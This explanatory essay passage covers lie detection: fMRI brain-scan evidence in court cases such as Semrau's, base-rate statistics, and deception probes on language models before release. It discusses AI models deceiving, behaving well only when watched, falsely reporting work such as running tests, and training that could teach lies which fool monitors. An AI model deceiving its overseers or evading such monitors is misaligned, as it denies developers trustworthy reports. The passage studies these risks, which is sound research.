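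Supporters reply that training on outputs alone has the same weakness, since it rewards lies that people fail to notice. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, argues that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but not for activations. Activations might also help developers train for things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He adds that he doesn't yet trust any lie detector, so developers may not lose a useful test by training on activations.

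*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the critics' case against the straightforward version of this training for language models, but supports research into other versions. Its example is the human brain, which it claims has an innate reward that responds to the mere belief that a friend is happy or suffering.

Much of the disagreement is about what repeated training does to a model's activations. Nanda worries most about refitting the probe during training, because he expects this to eventually produce models that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, he thinks researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. Refitting did better in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments than he feared, since only the refitted probes improved behaviour and new probes still worked. But the fine-tuning was limited, and the researchers leave open what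 stronger optimization would do. Until someone tests that, Cundy and Gleave's advice to keep a separate monitor out of training seems sensible, even for developers who use another detector during training. The separate monitor would have to differ enough from the training detector that the same lies don't fool both.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI's public statements on this question concern written reasoning rather than activations. The company says it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. However, its announcement, reposted as *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, reports that it accidentally included scores based on this reasoning when training some released models. OpenAI corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that monitoring had become less reliable. Redwood Research mostly agreed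 with the company's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A developer could make the same mistake with a probe by accidentally including its scores in training.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does not seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor. This is reassuring about ordinary training, but it doesn't show what would happen if the monitor's output affected the reward.

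Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply methods for understanding models' internals, favours using these methods in training and has a commercial interest in their use. *Intentional design*, which it published, describes current practice as expensive guesswork in which developers discover the results only after training a model. One commenter on Nanda's post objected to the prospect of Goodfire selling such methods to leading AI developers because they feared losing an independent test.

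Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote in February 2026 that he would be very surprised if leading developers used activations this way soon, because changing their training systems would be so troublesome. When a commenter asked why a developer couldn't just use a probe's output as part of the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying". Another commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most. Nanda also noted that the reward models developers have long used are much like linear probes on a model's last layer.

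## Evidence from use in courts and in model releases

A suspect who takes a lie-detection test in a real case has far more at stake than a laboratory volunteer. He or his lawyer can also choose the examiner, help write the questions and decide whether anyone else hears the result. Experiments leave out most of these conditions, so only real cases can show how a test performs under them. The main weakness of real cases as evidence is that usually only the suspect knows whether he lied, so nobody can independently count the test's errors.

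The two companies that sold brain scans for such cases, No Lie MRI and Cephos, licensed the technology from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of South Carolina, which had applied for patents (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012, *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*). Steven Laken, who founded Cephos in 2004, co-authored Kozel's ring-or-watch and sabotage studies.

### Three scans of Lorne Semrau

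Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care to nursing-home patients in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of fraud because the companies had billed for a better-paid service than the one the psychiatrists had recorded. Semrau replied that the billing codes were confusing and that he had acted in good faith. According to *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Judge Stranch, 2012), Semrau's lawyer asked Laken to test this claim in the scanner. Laken agreed to do the test and testify about it for free.

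On 30 December 2009 Laken scanned Semrau twice, for about 16 minutes each time. The first scan covered the billing codes, with questions such as whether he had used one of them "to cheat or defraud Medicare". The second covered separate charges about billing for tests of involuntary movement. Neutral questions, such as whether it was Tuesday, provided a baseline. For each question about the charges, an on-screen cue told Semrau to lie or tell the truth.

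So even this real case involved instructed lies. If Semrau was innocent, he would falsely confess to cheating when cued to lie and honestly deny it when cued to tell the truth. If he was guilty and kept to his story, he would give the same answers, but the confession would be true and the denial false. Laken had to infer from the brain activity which answers were lies. He also had to rely on Semrau to follow the cues, and Shen's *Brain Scans as Evidence* includes such compliance among the issues the case raised.

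| Scan | Subject of the questions | Laken's finding | Jury's verdict on those charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009 | Billing codes | Not deceptive | Guilty on three counts |
| 30 December 2009 | Movement tests | Deceptive | Not guilty |
| 12 January 2010 | Movement tests, with shorter questions | Not deceptive | Not guilty |

We cannot tell from the verdicts which scans were right. A jury acquits when it has a reasonable doubt, even if it suspects the defendant is lying, and this jury never heard about the scans.

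Laken blamed the "deceptive" finding on fatigue, because Semrau had complained of being very tired after the second scan. He also told the court that fMRI lie detection had "a huge false positive problem", and that in one study truthful people were identified as truthful only 6% of the time. If each scan found an honest person "not deceptive" only 6% of the time, and the scans were independent, an honest person would get that result on at least two of three scans only about 1% of the time. Laken's report also described a "not deceptive" finding as 100% accurate, which would mean that a liar never got one. Semrau got two, so these error rates seem to describe his tests poorly whether he was honest or not.

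### Why the court excluded the scans

American courts use one of two main standards for scientific evidence. Under the Frye standard, named after a 1923 polygraph case, scientists in the field must generally accept the method. Under the broader Daubert standard, which the Supreme Court set for federal courts in 1993, judges consider general acceptance along with whether the method can be tested or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, and the standards that control its use.

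Magistrate Judge Tu Pham held a two-day hearing on Semrau's scans in 2010. He found that researchers had tested the method in laboratories and published the results in peer-reviewed journals, but he concluded that its real-life error rate was unknown. He cited Laken's own publications in support, according to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*. According to the article on the sabotage experiment, its volunteers had faced less jeopardy than people in real cases. Pham also found that scientists did not generally accept the method for real-world use.

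According to Langleben and Moriarty, Pham also noted that the researchers in all the studies he reviewed had told people to lie, at least to some extent, so the scans might have detected compliance with the task instead of deception.

In the opinion, Stranch questioned whether more research could establish the unknown error rate, since Laken himself had asked what the "baseline truth" was in the real world. If Semrau alone knew whether he had meant to defraud anyone, researchers could not score his three results as right or wrong, and the same would be true of many other cases they might collect.

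The court also found problems with how Laken had tested Semrau. Semrau was 63, while the people in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50. None of the studies seemed to have repeated a test because the first results disagreed, and Pham asked whether a fourth scan would have shown deception again. Repeating a test until it gives the desired answer can make even an accurate detector useless. If errors were independent, a liar would pass at least one of three scans about 25% of the time at the 91% hit rate of Davatzikos's classifier.

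A separate rule allows a court to exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead a jury than to help it, and Pham gave three reasons for applying it. First, the prosecution had not known about the scans, so Semrau's lawyer could have kept a bad result secret and Semrau risked nothing by taking them. Second, courts in that circuit regarded lie-detector results as highly prejudicial when a party used them only to make a witness more believable. Third, Laken could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall. He admitted that Semrau might have lied on some of the important questions, and he could not say how many lies would still have produced the same result.

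The trial court adopted Pham's recommendation, and the Sixth Circuit upheld it in September 2012. The appeal judges considered only whether the trial court had used its discretion reasonably in excluding the scans, and they could not consider research published after the hearing. A later court could therefore reach a different result with better evidence, and Stranch wrote that this may well happen. *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012), a comment on the Stanford Law School site, called the ruling right, at least given what people then knew about the method.

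### Other courts

A New York court had rejected a Cephos scan a few weeks before Pham's ruling. In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services*, an employment case, the plaintiff wanted to use the scan to support a witness's credibility. The judge excluded it without a hearing because scientists did not generally accept the method and because deciding whom to believe is the jury's job.

In August 2012 a Maryland judge, Eric Johnson, excluded a brain scan from evidence in a murder case. Gary Smith, a former soldier, said that his roommate had killed himself, and he offered a test by No Lie MRI as evidence that he was telling the truth. Laris (2012) reports that Johnson heard three days of testimony but found no consensus that the results could be trusted. The jury convicted Smith. Vice's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials* later reported that appeal courts had overturned this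 conviction and an earlier one, and that Smith was due to stand trial a third time.

These rulings do not bind most other courts, and some proceedings have looser rules of evidence. Langleben and Moriarty thought that courts might first admit a scan when a defendant facing the death penalty argued for a lesser sentence, or when a convicted person claimed to have new evidence of innocence. Laken testified in Semrau's case that a South Carolina court had already heard fMRI lie-detection evidence after a conviction, but it is unclear what that court did with it. In 2011, France passed a law that bans commercial brain imaging but allows experts to use it in court proceedings.

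The scientific objection that decided the Maryland case still applied in 2016, when the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience said the general consensus about the method's value as evidence had not changed.

### Lies on a résumé

Researchers can overcome the lack of ground truth by testing lies about facts they can check. Hakun, Langleben and colleagues tried this with a 53-year-old *Washington Post* reporter who wanted to write about the method. He pretended to apply for a science-writing job that required military service, a college degree and two published books. Langleben played the recruiter and told him to "employ whatever means necessary to be hired", but did not explicitly tell him to falsify anything.

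The reporter submitted a doctored résumé with forged documents. In the scanner he answered "yes" to six questions, 15 times each. Three concerned easily verified facts, such as whether he worked for the *Post*. The others asked whether he had written a certain book, graduated from Notre Dame and served in the military, and all three answers were lies. The researchers compared the brain activity for each of these doubtful answers with the average for the three known truths. Three of the researchers, who did not know which of the doubtful answers were lies, then judged the images together.

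The questions about the book and the degree produced the expected activity in the frontal and parietal lobes. The military question did not produce the frontal activity, so an expert looking for the usual pattern might have mistaken this lie for the truth. The signal was stronger in the amygdala and the hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory. The reporter had once accompanied a Marine unit, and said afterwards that he used this experience to make his answer feel less like a lie. Hakun and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, along with his feelings about the Marines and a possible effect of emotion on the frontal lobes.

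Two hits out of three lies by one man cannot establish a hit rate, and the experiment cannot be used to estimate false alarms because none of the doubtful items was true. The pictures beside the questions could also have affected the signal, since a diploma looks different from a photograph of a house. The design is useful because an employer can check a claim such as a degree with the university. Researchers could in principle recruit many people with true and false claims, scan them and verify the answers later. In this experiment, though, the reporter was playing a part and would not have lost a job if the scan had exposed him.

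### Whether courts should wait for better evidence

Langleben and Moriarty want larger studies, modelled on clinical trials of new drugs. The studies would mix a few liars with many honest people, vary the stakes and the kinds of people tested, and measure the effect of countermeasures. They estimate that this would take hundreds of participants and cost millions of dollars. They want public funding because the companies cannot afford the studies and have an interest in the outcome.

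Langleben and Moriarty oppose using the scans as evidence before then, but also oppose a ban. Others had proposed banning the tests outside research until they were shown to be highly effective, and Moriarty herself had urged courts in 2009 to impose a moratorium. By 2012 she and Langleben saw no need for legislation, since the companies were very small and lawmakers had never banned the polygraph outright. They also thought fMRI lie detection had a better scientific basis than much of the forensic evidence courts accept, such as handwriting comparison. They took this as a reason not to repeat the mistake of admitting a method too early.

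Frederick Schauer, a law professor, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, in an argument summarized in *Fred Schauer* (Rakoff, 2026). Without the scans, jurors judge witnesses by their manner, and many studies have found such judgements unreliable. Schauer argued that flawed science might still be better than "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors". Courts also admit most other evidence under much looser rules and leave it to the opposing lawyer to expose its faults. He thought they should treat experimental science similarly if it had real support, a change that would require the Supreme Court to abandon Daubert.

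Schauer also said that the accuracy a court needs depends on what the evidence is used for. In a lecture described in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, he conservatively estimated the accuracy of fMRI lie detection at 60%, about the best that untrained people achieve. He considered this far too low to prove guilt but enough to create reasonable doubt when a defendant offers it as evidence of innocence.

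The argument about standards is stronger than the example. Suppose that jurors think a defendant is 95% likely to be guilty, and that a test correctly classifies 60% of liars and 60% of honest people. Among 1,000 such defendants, the test would clear 380 of the 950 guilty ones and 30 of the 50 innocent ones. Someone it cleared would still be about 93% likely to be guilty. A result that clears the defendant is even weaker evidence if the defence can repeat the test and show the jury only the best result. Jurors would also still watch the witness, so the scan would supplement their unreliable impressions rather than replace them.

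The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor at Dartmouth College, would keep neural lie detection out of court because the error rates are significant and hard to determine. Uncertain error rates are also a serious problem for Schauer's approach, because a jury that does not know how often a test fails cannot decide how much weight to give it. Rakoff, a federal judge who was a friend of Schauer's, thinks Daubert has kept much junk science away from juries and is not sure that a looser rule would do the same.

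Another worry is that jurors might believe a brain scan too readily. Early studies suggested that brain images were unusually persuasive, but Langleben and Moriarty cite a later large study with a meta-analysis in which the images made no difference to mock jurors' decisions. However, those jurors were deciding whether a defendant had intended harm, and a scan that supposedly shows the defendant is lying bears much more directly on the verdict.

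### How often a positive result is right

A court needs more than a known error rate to judge how far to trust a result. In his report, Laken treated 6% as the chance that a "deceptive" result was correct, although the study he relied on had measured how often the method recognised truthful people. Peter Imrey, a statistician, told the court that this was mathematically wrong. The chance that a "deceptive" result is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of the people tested who are lying, as the earlier example of one liar among 100 honest people showed.

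If *p* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

chance that a positive result is right = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The probability that a positive result is right is the number of liars the test flags divided by the total number of people it flags. Davatzikos's classifier had a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 14%. If 500 of 1,000 people were lying, it would flag 455 liars and 70 honest people, so about 87% of positive results would be right. If only 50 were lying, it would flag about 46 liars and 133 honest people, so only about 25% would be right.

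| Share of people lying | Positive result is right | Negative result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 51% |
| 50% | 87% | 91% |
| 5% | 25% | 99% |

The top row matters for cases like those of Semrau and Smith, in which the defence offers a negative result as evidence of honesty. If nine in ten defendants who took the test were lying, a negative result would be right only about half the time. If an employer screened mostly honest staff, most of the people flagged as lying would be telling the truth. Langleben and Moriarty doubt that any lie detector will ever be accurate enough to screen large groups of mostly honest people.

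These percentages may be optimistic. The confidence interval for the classifier's false alarm rate extends to 33%. At that rate, if one person in twenty were lying, only about 13% of positive results would be correct.

### Checking a model before release

A developer who runs a deception probe on a new model before releasing it has the same base-rate problem, usually in a more extreme form. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, roughly the figures Goldowsky-Dill's group reported at their chosen threshold. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, then 100,000 responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags 95 of these and 999 honest ones, so about 9% of the flagged responses are deceptive.

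Zhang's weaker probe detected 18.9% of falsified reports. With that hit rate, and the same base rate and false alarm rate, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

An alarm can still be useful if it leads to a closer look. The 95-to-1 probe would flag 1,094 of 100,000 responses, and about one in twelve of those would be deceptive, compared with one in a thousand overall. A developer can have people or another model check that many transcripts. This is much less risky than treating each alarm as proof. Doctors similarly follow a positive screening test with further tests before treatment.

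The same numbers make it hard to measure how often a model deceives. The probe would flag 1,094 responses from the model that deceives once in a thousand. But if its false alarm rate on the new model's responses were 1.1% instead of 1%, it would flag 1,100 responses from a completely honest model. To tell these models apart, the developer would need to know the false alarm rate for the kinds of prompts in the test to within less than a tenth of a percentage point.

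Reviewing only the flagged responses would also leave the hit rate unknown. The probe misses 5 of the 100 deceptive responses, and these are among the 98,906 it did not flag. Reviewers who sampled the unflagged responses at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one. Finding none in the first thousand would be consistent with either an excellent probe or one that misses most of the deception. Planting known lies among the test responses would take less work, but it would again be unclear whether lies made for a test resemble the ones the developer is worried about.

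Developers have some advantages over Laken. They can give the recorded activations to an outside evaluator and test the probe on thousands of responses. They can also check some claims against records. If an agent reports that it ran a set of software tests, the computer's logs show whether it did, but not whether a false report was a lie or a mistake.

The Semrau case also suggests what a developer would need to disclose for a deception check to count as evidence in a system card, the document that describes a new model's capabilities and safety tests. Laken chose the questions with the defence, repeated a test after an unwelcome result and could give only an overall verdict. A developer could try several probes, layers and thresholds and publish the most reassuring result. An outside evaluator could guard against this by fixing the probe and threshold before the test, choosing some of the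 prompts and recording every attempt. The evaluator would also need the error rates for each kind of situation, because a low average deception score over many honest responses could hide a few serious lies.
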